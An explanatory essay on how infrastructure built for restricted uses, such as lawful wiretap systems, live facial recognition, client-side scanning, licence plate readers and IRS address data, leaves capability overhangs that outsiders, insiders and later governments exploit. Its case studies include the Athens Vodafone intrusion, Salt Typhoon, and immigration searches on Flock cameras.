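# Capability Overhang from Infrastructure Built for Restricted Uses

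## What does it mean for a restricted system to leave a capability overhang?

Governments and companies often allow a technology for one narrow purpose and forbid it for others. Police may listen to a suspect's phone calls if a judge has signed a warrant. An export-control agency may want to check which country an AI chip is in, and promise not to look at what the owner computes with it. But even a narrow use requires someone to install equipment, write software, train staff and pass laws, and the result can usually do much more than the permission covers. The part that goes unused is a capability overhang. People have argued for decades about whether it undermines the limits on surveillance, and the same question now comes up in plans for controlling AI.

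A restricted use is one that the rules allow only for stated purposes, against stated targets or under stated conditions. Its enabling infrastructure is everything the use needs, including trained staff and legal powers as well as equipment, software and data. Safeguards are the limits that hold the infrastructure to the restricted use, and they may be legal (a warrant requirement), organisational (a second official who must approve each search) or technical (a camera system that deletes its footage after a day). The capability overhang is what the infrastructure could do beyond the restricted use. The line between a technical safeguard and a plain lack of ability is not always clear. A street camera with no microphone has no overhang for sound, but one whose microphone is switched off by software does, because a software update could turn it on.

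A restricted system leaves a capability overhang when a rule or design choice keeps one of its abilities idle. In writing about AI, the phrase usually refers to abilities that lie idle because people have not found them or have not got round to using them. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, a policy post for OpenAI, applies it to a gap in adoption, reporting that the typical power user draws on about seven times more of the models' "thinking capabilities" than the typical user does. An older usage refers to abilities that are still unknown. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote, in a passage that Willison (2023) reposted, that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of the model's abilities.

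### Why a narrow use often needs a general capability

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition* page describes the technology as a real-time aid for finding people on a "watchlist". The list is narrow, but the software has to process every passer-by's face to check who is on it. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, or roughly one for every 2,700 people, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). A trial by London's rail police cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

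The system is restricted only at the last step, when the software checks a face against the list. The lamppost mounts, video link, matching software and officers waiting down the street are the same whoever is listed. If the list named people who attended a demonstration instead of wanted offenders, nothing else in the system would have to change.

Client-side scanning, which checks content on a person's own device before encryption, is built the same way. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, in which a child-protection body supplies a list of "hashes", short fingerprints computed from known images of abuse. Software computes the same kind of fingerprint from each of the user's pictures and looks for a match. The matching works equally well for any other picture, and the paper concludes that the scan is limited to abuse images only by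 policy decisions, and to still images only by the lack of a software update. Jonathan Mayer and Anunay Kulshrestha, who built a working prototype of such a system, reached the same conclusion about their own design. They wrote that a service "could simply swap in any content-matching database" (quoted in Engadget's *Researchers say they built a CSAM detection system like Apple's*).

The overhang differs from system to system. Fingerprint matching finds copies of known pictures, even after small changes such as a new file size. It could find everyone who has saved a particular banned poster, but not everyone who has photographed a police station. A machine-learning classifier could find them if someone trained it on such photographs, so it leaves a wider overhang because it can recognize new images of a given type.

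Not every restricted use examines everyone. A telephone tap can be confined to the line named in the warrant, but nobody knows in advance whose line a judge will name, so the operator must be able to tap any of them. Taps therefore differ greatly from the cameras in how they affect privacy today, but less in what a later government could do with the equipment. Some restricted uses leave almost no new capability behind. For example, a locksmith who opens one flat under a court order has not made the next flat any easier to open.

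### The argument, premise by premise

The case that the overhang undermines the limits can run in four lines:

1. The restricted use requires a general capability.
2. The general capability lowers the conversion cost, meaning what it takes to turn the system to an unauthorised use.
3. Safeguards are easier to change than infrastructure is to remove.
4. So the safeguards protect less than they seem to.

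Engineers can check whether a use requires a general capability for each system. The uses of the cameras and scanners just described do require one, but engineers dispute whether this has to be so, since a cleverer design might do the permitted job and little else.

The claim that an existing capability makes further uses cheaper is also factual, at least as to direction. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003), a law-review article, illustrates the politics with a hypothetical vote on street cameras. In the example, 20% of voters want no cameras. Another 20% want cameras only if the police recycle the tapes quickly and don't use face recognition. The remaining 60% want face recognition and permanent archives, but would accept plain cameras if they could get nothing more. In each of the two pro-camera groups, 30% would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for the full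 system therefore gets 70% of the 60%, or 42% of the vote, and fails. A proposal for plain cameras gets the same 42% plus 14% from the group that wants only limited cameras, and passes with 56%.

A few years later the cameras are up, and someone proposes adding face recognition and archives at no extra cost. Because the objection about expense no longer applies, 60% vote in favour, though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The 14% who voted for plain cameras because they wanted nothing more have helped to bring about the outcome they most dislike.

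The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the upgrade coming "at no extra cost". A fuller version of the example requires a majority of 55% to change the law. If the upgrade were still expensive enough to put off one in ten of its supporters, the vote would come to 54% and the cameras would stay as they were. So the example supports making conversion expensive at least as much as it supports refusing the cameras, and Volokh does allow for special cameras that would be costly to convert, and for a constitutional bar on the second step. He rejects the reply that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later, because the moderates who can decide how they vote on plain cameras will be outvoted by other people when the upgrade comes up.

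Conversion cost has four parts, and infrastructure may not lower all of them. One is money for poles, wiring, storage and protection against vandals. Another is time for learning as well as installation. Volokh makes this point about school vouchers, where officials who have run a small programme for some years know how to run a large one, and voters trust them more to do it.

Cooperation means the help or consent of the people and institutions a use depends on, such as engineers, phone companies, junior staff and courts. A register of gun owners shows how a system can remove the need to persuade one of them. Without a register, American police who wanted to confiscate guns would have to search every house, which the Constitution forbids. With a register, a judge may find probable cause to search each registered owner's home, because the register supplies the evidence required under existing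 search law.

The last part is exposure, the public notice that a conversion attracts. House-to-house searches for guns would anger even people who own none, while a new watchlist entry angers nobody because only the police see it. Abelson and colleagues similarly complain that phone operating systems are so opaque that outsiders would struggle to verify what a scanner was looking for. Designers probably neglect exposure more often than the other parts, even though a system that is easy to convert but impossible to convert quietly is much safer than one that can be converted both easily and quietly.

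A capability overhang is measured against what would have happened without the restricted system. If a government set on abuse would have built the system anyway, the existing infrastructure saves it only the difference between the cost of building from scratch and the cost of converting what already exists. Disagreement over what the government would have done otherwise is about how much the infrastructure lowers that cost.

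The third premise, about safeguards and infrastructure, is harder to settle. Safeguards are clearly easier to change than infrastructure, since an official can edit a watchlist in a minute and a parliament can amend a statute in a session, whereas a camera network has owners, a budget and users who would miss it. But rules that are easy to loosen may be easy to tighten too. The British Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog on 4 November 2026, when police cameras were already in use. Campaigners had wanted the police to stop until Parliament legislated. They did not get that, but the rules still moved towards more control.

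In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen criticise the assumption, which they think is still common in surveillance studies, that surveillance technologies spread automatically and remake society to fit their own logic. The four-line argument doesn't depend on that assumption. It requires only that misuse becomes easier and therefore more likely. Abelson and colleagues make a stronger claim when they write that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them". That is a forecast, and supporting it requires a record of actual cases.

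The conclusion also allows that the safeguards may protect a great deal, even if they protect less than they seem to. A person could accept all four lines and still want the cameras.

### Function creep, and what the term leaves out

Critics usually call the growth of a system beyond its purpose "function creep". Koops (2021) observed in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term but nobody had written a paper about the concept. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, meaning what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing something different in kind, and imperceptible because it looks like more of the same while it is happening. For example, expanding a watchlist from 1,000 wanted offenders to 2,000 only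 makes it longer, but adding witnesses changes what the system is used for, even though its operators may notice only a longer list.

Koops also points out that "function creep" is a pejorative term. People apply it to new uses they object to, and a supporter of the same change would probably call it progress. So counting the cases that carry the label does not measure harm, and the label alone does not explain what is wrong with a new use. According to Koops, critics can still use it in debate to demand an argument about a change that had passed as routine.

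In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that the term "creep" gives designers too much credit by treating repurposing as a lapse in an otherwise controlled system, when it is how algorithmic systems normally operate. One of the essay's cases involves no new use. The UN World Food Programme held biometric data on people receiving aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to intelligence agencies, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to the United States and retaliate. The Programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. If the workers judged the danger correctly, an overhang can put people at risk even when everyone follows the rules, because others believe it exists.

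A system can also change without acquiring a new purpose. Markus Naarttijärvi, who studied decades of Swedish surveillance law, distinguishes three axes in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022): depth, scope and safeguards. Depth is how detailed a picture the surveillance gives of a person. Scope, the subject of most talk of function creep, is the range of people, groups or phenomena that the surveillance may cover. Depth can increase without any decision by government, so an overhang may grow even if the law doesn't change. Records of the numbers called from a landline in the 1960s and minute-by-minute records of a mobile phone's location are both "metadata", but they disclose very different things about a person's life.

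### Four routes to misuse

The most visible route is lawful widening of purpose, in which a legislature or ministry openly authorises a new use for a system that is already running. British Home Office documents now describe live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, and the campaign group Big Brother Watch has criticised the expansion, according to The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). Whether this counts as misuse depends on what one thinks of the new purpose, the same difficulty that arises with the term "creep". Abelson and colleagues expect the uses of scanning to widen in a similar way, from images of child abuse to court orders against intimate pictures shared without consent, and then to lawsuits from copyright owners.

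Safeguard rollback keeps a system's purpose but weakens the protections around it. Naarttijärvi's Verfassungsblog essay describes a pattern in which lawmakers accept a power because its limits are strict, and the government later argues that those limits stop the power from working. Amendments that loosen the limits tend to be intricate and legalistic, so they attract less attention than a new purpose would. In terms of conversion cost, exposure is therefore low.

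Insiders can misuse a system without any change to the rules. A police officer might look up a former partner, or a government might ignore its own statute. Insiders already have the equipment, training and password, so the main remaining deterrent for someone acting alone is the chance of getting caught. A government that breaks its own law also needs staff who will carry out the order, and their refusal may be the last safeguard.

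Outsiders can also capture a capability that somebody else built. *Bugs in our Pockets* lists potential attackers ranging from hostile states and criminals to the user's intimate partner, and describes a scanner on the device as a weakness because most devices have vulnerabilities that an attacker could use. Warrants and purpose rules do not stop these attackers. The third premise is irrelevant here because outsiders, like insiders, can get around a safeguard without changing it. A constitutional ban on new purposes could block lawful widening but would not protect against a stolen password. For that, the operator needs access controls and logs, or a system that holds less to steal.

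## What happened when telephone networks were built to be tapped?

Since 1994, the United States has required phone companies to build the ability to tap calls into their networks, and many other countries have similar rules. This makes telephone interception one of the longest-running tests of whether people use restricted-use equipment for other purposes. Intruders have reached the tapping equipment or the records it produces three times, once in Greece and twice in the United States.

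### How an exchange copies a call

In lawful interception, a network operator gives the authorities legally authorized access to communications. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) explains how this works on the AXE, a telephone switch made by the Swedish company Ericsson. A switch is the large computer that connects one phone to another. A police officer obtains a warrant from a court and takes it to the phone company, where an employee types the request into management software that Ericsson sells as an option. When the suspect's phone is in use, a second program, inside the switch, copies the conversation into a second stream and sends it down a line that the police use, while the original call goes through as normal.

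A mobile network encrypts the radio link between a handset and the nearest mast, but the call then crosses the operator's core network without that encryption. Someone who taps a switch there can therefore listen to the call, even from a distance.

The management software lists the taps that the company's staff have requested, and the switch keeps a separate list of the taps that are running. Every running tap should match a request, so an auditor can look for illegal taps by comparing the lists. The copying program works on any number it receives, with or without a warrant. The warrant therefore protects people only while the company's staff insist on seeing one and nobody else can reach the program.

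Police often want only the phone numbers involved in a call. A "pen register" records the numbers that a phone calls, and a "trap and trace" records the numbers that call it, but neither records what anyone says.

### What American law required

In the 1990s the FBI argued that digital communications were making the old methods of wiretapping useless and asked for a law that guaranteed access, according to Nextgov/FCW's *It's time to rethink how wiretaps work after Chinese hack, experts say* (2024). Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in 1994. Its central clause, reproduced in OpenJurist's *47 USC 1002*, requires a phone company to ensure that its equipment can quickly isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, "to the exclusion of any other communications", under a court order or other lawful authorisation.

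Every line still has to be tappable, but Congress set some limits. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 47, §1002*, a company does not have to break its customers' encryption unless it supplied the encryption and has the keys. The Act's definitions, in *47 USCA s 1001*, also exclude businesses "engaged in providing information services".

The industry was slow to comply. In September 1998 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees the Act, gave all carriers until 30 June 2000 to do so because the necessary equipment was not available, according to a chronology in the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*. The FBI was also objecting to the industry's draft standard because it believed the draft left out capabilities that the law required.

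The next argument was about the internet. In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration petitioned the FCC, and in 2005 the FCC extended the Act to broadband providers that run their own facilities and to "interconnected" internet telephony services, which let people make phone calls over an internet connection. A federal appeals court upheld the decision, as Converge Digest's *Court Affirms FCC VoIP CALEA Ruling* reported. The FCC held the new companies to a deadline of 14 May 2007 and let carriers hire outside firms, or "trusted third parties", to help them comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

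The purpose was still interception under legal authority, but the infrastructure that enabled it grew, and the overhang grew with it. This looks like lawful widening of purpose but doesn't quite fit, because the purpose itself didn't widen.

The Act required companies to build in the ability to wiretap, but the FCC left the engineering to them. They could develop their own systems, buy them from an equipment maker or rely on a third party. Crystal Morin, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst now at the security company Sysdig, told Nextgov/FCW that the Act set no minimum cybersecurity standards.

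### The Athens affair

Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, had not bought Ericsson's interception option. In early 2003, however, its technicians upgraded its switches to a new release of Ericsson's software that included the copying program, which Ericsson disclosed in a letter accompanying the upgrade. From then on the switches could tap calls, but Vodafone did not have the management software used to order lawful taps, so it had no list of requests to compare against when checking for unlawful ones.

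Prevelakis and Spinellis reconstructed what happened next from parliamentary depositions, technical documents and interviews. In June 2004 somebody began registering mobile phones to receive the copied calls, and by early August there were 14 of these "shadow phones". Between 4 and 10 August the intruders installed their own software in three exchanges. They had finished entering the target numbers by 11 August, two days before the Athens Olympics opened. In October they installed the software in a fourth exchange but did not use it there for monitoring.

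The intruders' software started taps directly, using the copying program the upgrade had installed. When a target made or received a call, the switch connected a shadow phone as it would have connected the police. It also texted the shadow phones the target's location and other details of the call.

The intruders tapped the phones of about 100 people, including the prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, senior military staff and Greece's European commissioner. They also tapped peace activists, civil rights campaigners, journalists and a Greek-American employee of the US embassy. Nobody has found any recordings, so it is unclear how many calls the intruders listened to.

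The software was equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code, much of which hid the rest. It stored the tapped numbers in a part of the switch's memory that the company's staff would not normally see, suppressed records of the intruders' activity and altered what technicians saw when they inspected the system. Prevelakis and Spinellis knew of no earlier case of a "rootkit", software that hides itself in this way, on a telephone switch.

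The intrusion came to light after the intruders updated their software on 24 January 2005 and accidentally stopped some text messages from getting through. Vodafone asked Ericsson to look into what seemed a minor fault. The switch regularly saves copies of its memory, and Ericsson's investigators searched these copies and found the list of tapped numbers, then the intruders' program.

Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March. Four days later Vodafone's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered technicians to remove it. On 9 March Costas Tsalikidis, the engineer in charge of network planning, died in an apparent suicide. Investigators have never established a link between his death and the tapping. Koronias informed the prime minister's office on 10 March. By coincidence, a Greek decree on lawful interception procedures took effect that day, about two years after the copying program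 arrived.

The investigation went badly. Prevelakis and Spinellis think removing the software warned the intruders, who could then switch off the shadow phones before anyone traced them. Their timeline suggests the warning may have come sooner, since the phones made no calls after 4 March. In July Vodafone upgraded two servers and wiped their access logs, and it also destroyed visitors' books under its normal retention policy. The switch had kept its transaction logs for only five days, to leave space for billing data. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006.

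In 2007 the culprits were still unknown. Few people anywhere could program an AXE switch at this level, but an Athens contractor had done much of Ericsson's development work for 15 years, so the skill was available locally. Some observers suspected staff at the companies involved, and others suspected an American intelligence agency. If the intruders came from outside, the case counts as capture by outsiders, and if an employee helped them, it also counts as insider misuse. In either case, nobody had to change a law or a company rule.

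The case also suggests how much an idle capability reduces the work needed to convert a system to a new use. The intruders did not have to write a program to copy live calls, which saved them time and considerable risk, but they still needed rare expertise and months of access. The larger benefit was probably a lower chance of being detected. Vodafone had no lawful taps to manage on these switches, so its staff had no reason to look at the tapping function.

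Buying the management software might not have stopped the intruders. An audit could in principle have found taps with no matching request, but intruders who could falsify what technicians saw might also have falsified the switch's list of taps. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend keeping such records where rogue software cannot alter them, for example on a separate monitoring computer.

### Salt Typhoon and the American carriers

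In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Chinese state-backed hacking group, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into the networks of large American internet and phone companies. The evidence about wiretaps was thin at that stage, and Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, wrote only that the hackers "might have accessed" the wiretap systems that CALEA requires.

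The FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, soon confirmed part of this in a joint statement. They said that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies, stolen customers' call records, and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some of the information that American law enforcement had requested under court orders.

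In December 2024, a senior FBI official told reporters on condition of anonymity that the hackers had accessed the CALEA wiretap environment, though it was not necessarily their first way in. At two companies, investigators found that the hackers had explored other parts of the network before moving to the CALEA system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say* (2024). Around 80 companies in the United States and abroad had fallen victim by then.

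Other claims have weaker support. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, wrote that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA forced companies to create. The FBI official's account does not support that as a general description. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* (2026) states that access to interception systems let the hackers target the calls of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the 2024 campaign. The joint statement confirms that the hackers reached some politicians' communications but does not tie this to the interception systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025) cited "public reporting" even for the claim that the hackers targeted court-approved access. None of these official accounts describes the hackers starting a tap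 of their own, as the intruders in Athens did.

The intruders may not have needed to operate the wiretap system, because such a system can be very useful to an intruder who never does. Phone companies also carry out orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreign governments' agents. China could learn from a list of tapped numbers which of its spies the Americans had found, and stealing that list requires only read access.

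The hackers would probably have attacked these companies even without CALEA. Call records alone are valuable, and the networks had other weaknesses. According to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026), a study that CISA commissioned warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecommunications. CISA kept the study from the public for four years. One weakness the study identified was in SS7, an old telecommunications protocol. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but not to break into the networks.

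Salt Typhoon is a clear case of capture by outsiders, but only partial evidence against the CALEA mandate. At the two companies where the FBI has described the order of events, CALEA did not give the hackers their initial access. Once they were inside, though, CALEA meant they could find court-ordered surveillance as well as ordinary customer data.

Senator Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told reporters he believed the hackers were "still inside", but acknowledged that intelligence agencies had given him conflicting assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack 'still inside' government*.

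In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA itself requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception, including in how they manage them, according to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025). DiMolfetta's *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (2026) reports that the agency later rolled back the safeguards it had adopted in response to the hacks. The bill it describes, from Warner and Senator Ted Cruz, would create voluntary best practices and an optional certificate. This safeguard rollback is unusual because the protections were meant to keep foreign hackers out, and withdrawing them gave the police no new power and left in place the carriers' duty to be able to tap.

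### The breach of the FBI's own network

On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries on one of its own systems. In early March, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, it told Congress that the system was unclassified and held "returns from legal process", including pen register and trap and trace results, along with personal information about the subjects of FBI investigations. The intruder had used the infrastructure of a commercial internet provider's vendor to get past the FBI's network security.

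Senior Justice Department officials classified the breach as a "major incident" on 23 March, according to Insurance Journal's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). Under a 2014 law on the security of government computers, the label covers breaches that are likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security or that expose a significant amount of personal data. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior official in the FBI's cyber division, said she knew of no such finding about the FBI's own systems since at least 2020, according to Politico's *FBI declares suspected Chinese hack of US surveillance system* (2026).

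An FBI spokesperson confirmed that the intruder had gained access through a third party and that the breach was a major incident. Much of the other reporting relies on unnamed sources. According to The Record's *FBI investigating 'suspicious activities' on agency network following February incident*, sources identified the system as the Digital Collection System Network, which connects to the FBI's wiretap and pen register tools. Two people told Nextgov/FCW that the breach had exposed the phone numbers of surveillance targets. Several news organisations reported that the FBI suspected China, but the Justice Department's notice to Congress did not name a culprit or specify what data the intruder might have compromised. There is no public evidence that the intruder started, stopped or altered a tap.

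This is another case of capture by outsiders, who reached data collected through surveillance. John Fokker, a former Dutch police cybercrime official, told Nextgov/FCW that such data could give a foreign service "a heads up" about which contacts to drop and whether an agent had been exposed.

The breach is weak evidence about CALEA in particular. The FBI would have to store its results somewhere even if phone companies had never built interception into their networks. Intruders also target police databases that have no connection to wiretaps. In November 2026 the FBI was reportedly investigating a suspected breach of the National Crime Information Center, which police across the country use to check warrants and criminal records, but it had not publicly confirmed a breach (Stevenson, 2026, *Cyberattacks disrupt US Government systems as FBI probes suspected breach*).

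### The case for the mandate

The police have a strong case for wiretaps. A criminal wiretap in the United States is directed at particular communications and needs approval from a judge, who must find that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. Federal and state judges have recently approved such taps in the low thousands a year, in a country with hundreds of millions of phones. These few taps can still be important because police are supposed to use them only where other methods won't work, such as in investigations of drug networks whose members trust only each other. John Ackerly, who managed technology policy in George W. Bush's White House, told Nextgov/FCW that the vast majority of requests were "trying to keep us safe", though he also called for tighter security.

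Phone companies also probably would not have preserved this access on their own. In 1998, four years after Congress made it compulsory, the FCC had to postpone the deadline because the equipment did not exist. Without a mandate, the police would have had access on some networks and not on others, and a careful criminal could have picked a company that was unable to carry out a warrant. The same reasoning applied to internet telephony in 2004.

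People would not necessarily have more privacy without built-in interception, either. If the phone company cannot isolate one suspect's calls, investigators may try to collect more traffic and filter it themselves, or break into the suspect's phone. CALEA at least requires the company, which does not work for the police, to separate the suspect's calls from everyone else's.

The police can point out that intruders did much of the known damage without using a tap. Salt Typhoon, for example, stole call records that carriers keep whether or not their networks can be tapped. Repealing CALEA would still leave phone companies badly defended.

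### The security engineers' reply

The engineers answer that police officers mostly obey warrants, but foreign intelligence services don't. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote after the first Salt Typhoon reports that hostile states "systematically target and successfully exploit these systems". Spinellis noted in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that two other security researchers, Matt Blaze and Steven Bellovin, had also come to see interception interfaces as targets for abuse after Athens.

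On this view, counting lawful taps is a mistake because the interception function covers every subscriber, however many orders judges sign. Vodafone Greece is the extreme case. Its switches had the function before the company had the software to order a lawful tap, and the only people known to have used the function in that period were criminals.

The engineers do not all draw the same conclusion. Green's argument points towards building no such access. Bellovin stressed logging and sound procedures, which would make interception systems safer without abolishing them, and Morin complained about missing standards. The difference matters a great deal to the police, who could accept strict standards but not the loss of access. Whether better design can remove most of the danger is an engineering question that comes up again with encryption back doors and client-side scanning.

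In a partial concession to the engineers, the FBI recommended after Salt Typhoon that Americans switch from ordinary text messages to end-to-end encrypted ones, according to EPIC. Only the sender and the recipient can read such messages, so neither foreign spies nor the FBI can read them by tapping the phone company.

The three intrusions are good evidence that interception systems attract capable outsiders and that phone companies and governments have guarded them poorly. They are weaker evidence that the mandate has done more harm than good. Judging that would require comparing what intruders learned through these systems with the crimes that taps helped to solve, and much of the information on both sides is secret. The known cases probably understate the harm, because discovering an intrusion depends on luck and good records. The Athens intruders exposed themselves with a faulty update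 after about five months of tapping. Many of the systems that Salt Typhoon breached lacked proper logging, according to Nextgov/FCW, so their owners may never find out everything the hackers did.

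## How do cameras and databases come to serve purposes they were not built for?

Cameras and databases usually acquire a new use without a break-in like those into telephone interception systems. Someone who already has a password runs a different kind of search, or one agency asks another for its records. There have been many examples in the United States since January 2025. The Trump administration's deportation campaign gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) an urgent need to find people, and other public bodies already held data on where those people lived and drove.

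### Licence plate readers

An automated licence plate reader photographs every passing car, and software turns the picture into text that police can search. Police departments buy the cameras to solve crimes. Illinois passed a law in 2020 to allow their use against expressway shootings, carjackings and other offences, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). In 2023 the state banned sharing the data with police investigating undocumented immigrants or out-of-state abortions.

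The market leader, Flock Safety, has more than 80,000 cameras in 49 states. Each customer's cameras form a "network", and the customer decides which other agencies may search it. A national lookup tool lets an officer search thousands of networks at once. *Immigration searches were conducted on Twin Falls Flock network* (Termite, 2026) explains that an agency can use the tool only if it opens its own cameras to the other agencies using it. So even a department with no interest in immigration has a reason to share, because it wants to follow its own suspects when they leave town.

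ICE had no contract with Flock, but it could use the company's camera network through police departments that did. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported in May 2025 that local and state police had made more than 4,000 searches for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Flock asks officers to type a reason for every search, and the practice became known because some had typed "ICE" or "illegal immigration".

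The most detailed account comes from Washington state, where the law bars local police from spending resources on civil immigration enforcement. Researchers at the University of Washington Center for Human Rights requested Flock settings and audit logs from 48 agencies for *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). At least eight agencies had shared their networks directly with the Border Patrol. The logs of at least ten other departments recorded Border Patrol searches that the departments had never explicitly authorised. Local officers also searched on federal agents' behalf. In May 2025, for example, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches across 89 networks and gave "ICE" as the reason. The researchers think these searches almost certainly broke state law.

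It is unclear how the Border Patrol got access to data from the ten departments that had not authorised it. The departments may have ticked the single box that turns on national lookup without realising what it did, or Flock may have given the Border Patrol more access than its customers knew about. The Illinois Secretary of State audited a sample of 12 police agencies and found that Flock lacked proper safeguards and was running a pilot programme with Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency. Flock's leadership was unaware of the pilot, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported that CBP regularly searched more than 80,000 cameras and that one police department did not know it was sharing data with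 CBP.

A week later the same audit found that police in Forest Park, Illinois, were also giving CBP access, through a Motorola system rather than Flock, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*. But *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*, a news report carried by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center, points out that the Secretary of State did not say CBP had been looking for immigration information. Border agents also investigate drug smuggling.

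Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide. Its chief legal officer described the Illinois finding as a communication error, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. In its defence, the company generally says that customers own their data and decide how to use it, and that its product blocks immigration searches where the law forbids them. Duffy (2026) reported in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* that the company added new auditing controls in August 2026.

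Immigration searches continued after the pause. Florida's wildlife police made 38 of them, each across more than 5,000 networks, according to a January 2026 audit log reported in 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. Florida's governor had enrolled nearly 800 of these officers the previous August in 287(g), a federal programme that gives state and local police some immigration powers, but the thousands of towns whose cameras they searched had made no such decision.

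In Twin Falls, Idaho, logs record at least 631 immigration-related searches in March, May and June 2026. Idaho law limits plate searches to investigating crimes and traffic accidents and finding missing or endangered people, and the police department's policy forbids immigration use. A police lieutenant told Termite that officers elsewhere answer to their own states' laws, and that the searches had returned no data from Twin Falls. The second claim may well be true, but outsiders can't check it in Flock's logs, which record only what an officer searched for. The lieutenant added that the department turns down requests for access from the FBI and immigration authorities every week. The department left the national lookup on 22 July.

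A camera can also help ICE without anyone running a search. Plate readers compare each passing car with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles, and the digital-rights group EFF found that ICE alone fills one of these lists, called "Immigration Violator". A department that selects it from a menu receives an alert whenever a listed car drives by. Police in Sparks, Nevada, use this hotlist even though their public web page lists immigration enforcement as a prohibited use.

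These conversions took almost no money or time, since they required only a word in a search form or a tick in a box. The main risk was exposure. Several cities cancelled or suspended their Flock contracts after reporters and researchers obtained the logs. That risk is now falling, because Flock has made the log entries vaguer and authorities have advised police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons, according to 404 Media.

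A new administration can sometimes use a permission granted to its predecessor. Fry and Johnson (2026) report in *He saw an abandoned trailer* that California let federal agencies put plate readers beside state highways in the last months of the Biden administration, and that as many as 40 now feed the Trump administration's databases. Supporters say the cameras help find serious criminals and missing people. Wu (2026) reports in *House Democrat presses FBI on license plate readers* that the FBI plans to acquire direct nationwide access to plate readers.

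### Tax records

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gathers addresses to collect taxes. In 1976, after President Nixon's White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list", Congress made tax information confidential, with exceptions. One exception lets another agency obtain a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation. The agency's head must make the request in writing, supply the taxpayer's name and address, and explain why the information is relevant. Only officials "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation may receive the address.

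The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) describes how ICE tried to use this exception. In February 2025, ICE asked for extensive data on about 700,000 people with deportation orders, and the IRS refused on legal grounds. In April, the two agencies signed a memorandum on address requests. In June, ICE asked for data on its "full alien population" of more than 7 million people, and an ICE official wrote that the "primary goal" was "to enrich" ICE's data. The IRS refused again.

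Within a week ICE submitted a third request, for the addresses of about 1.28 million people. Treasury officials told the IRS to bypass the lawyer who had been reviewing the requests and ask another, who approved the third request the same day. ICE had named a single employee as personally and directly engaged in all of the investigations. On 7 August the IRS handed over 47,289 addresses.

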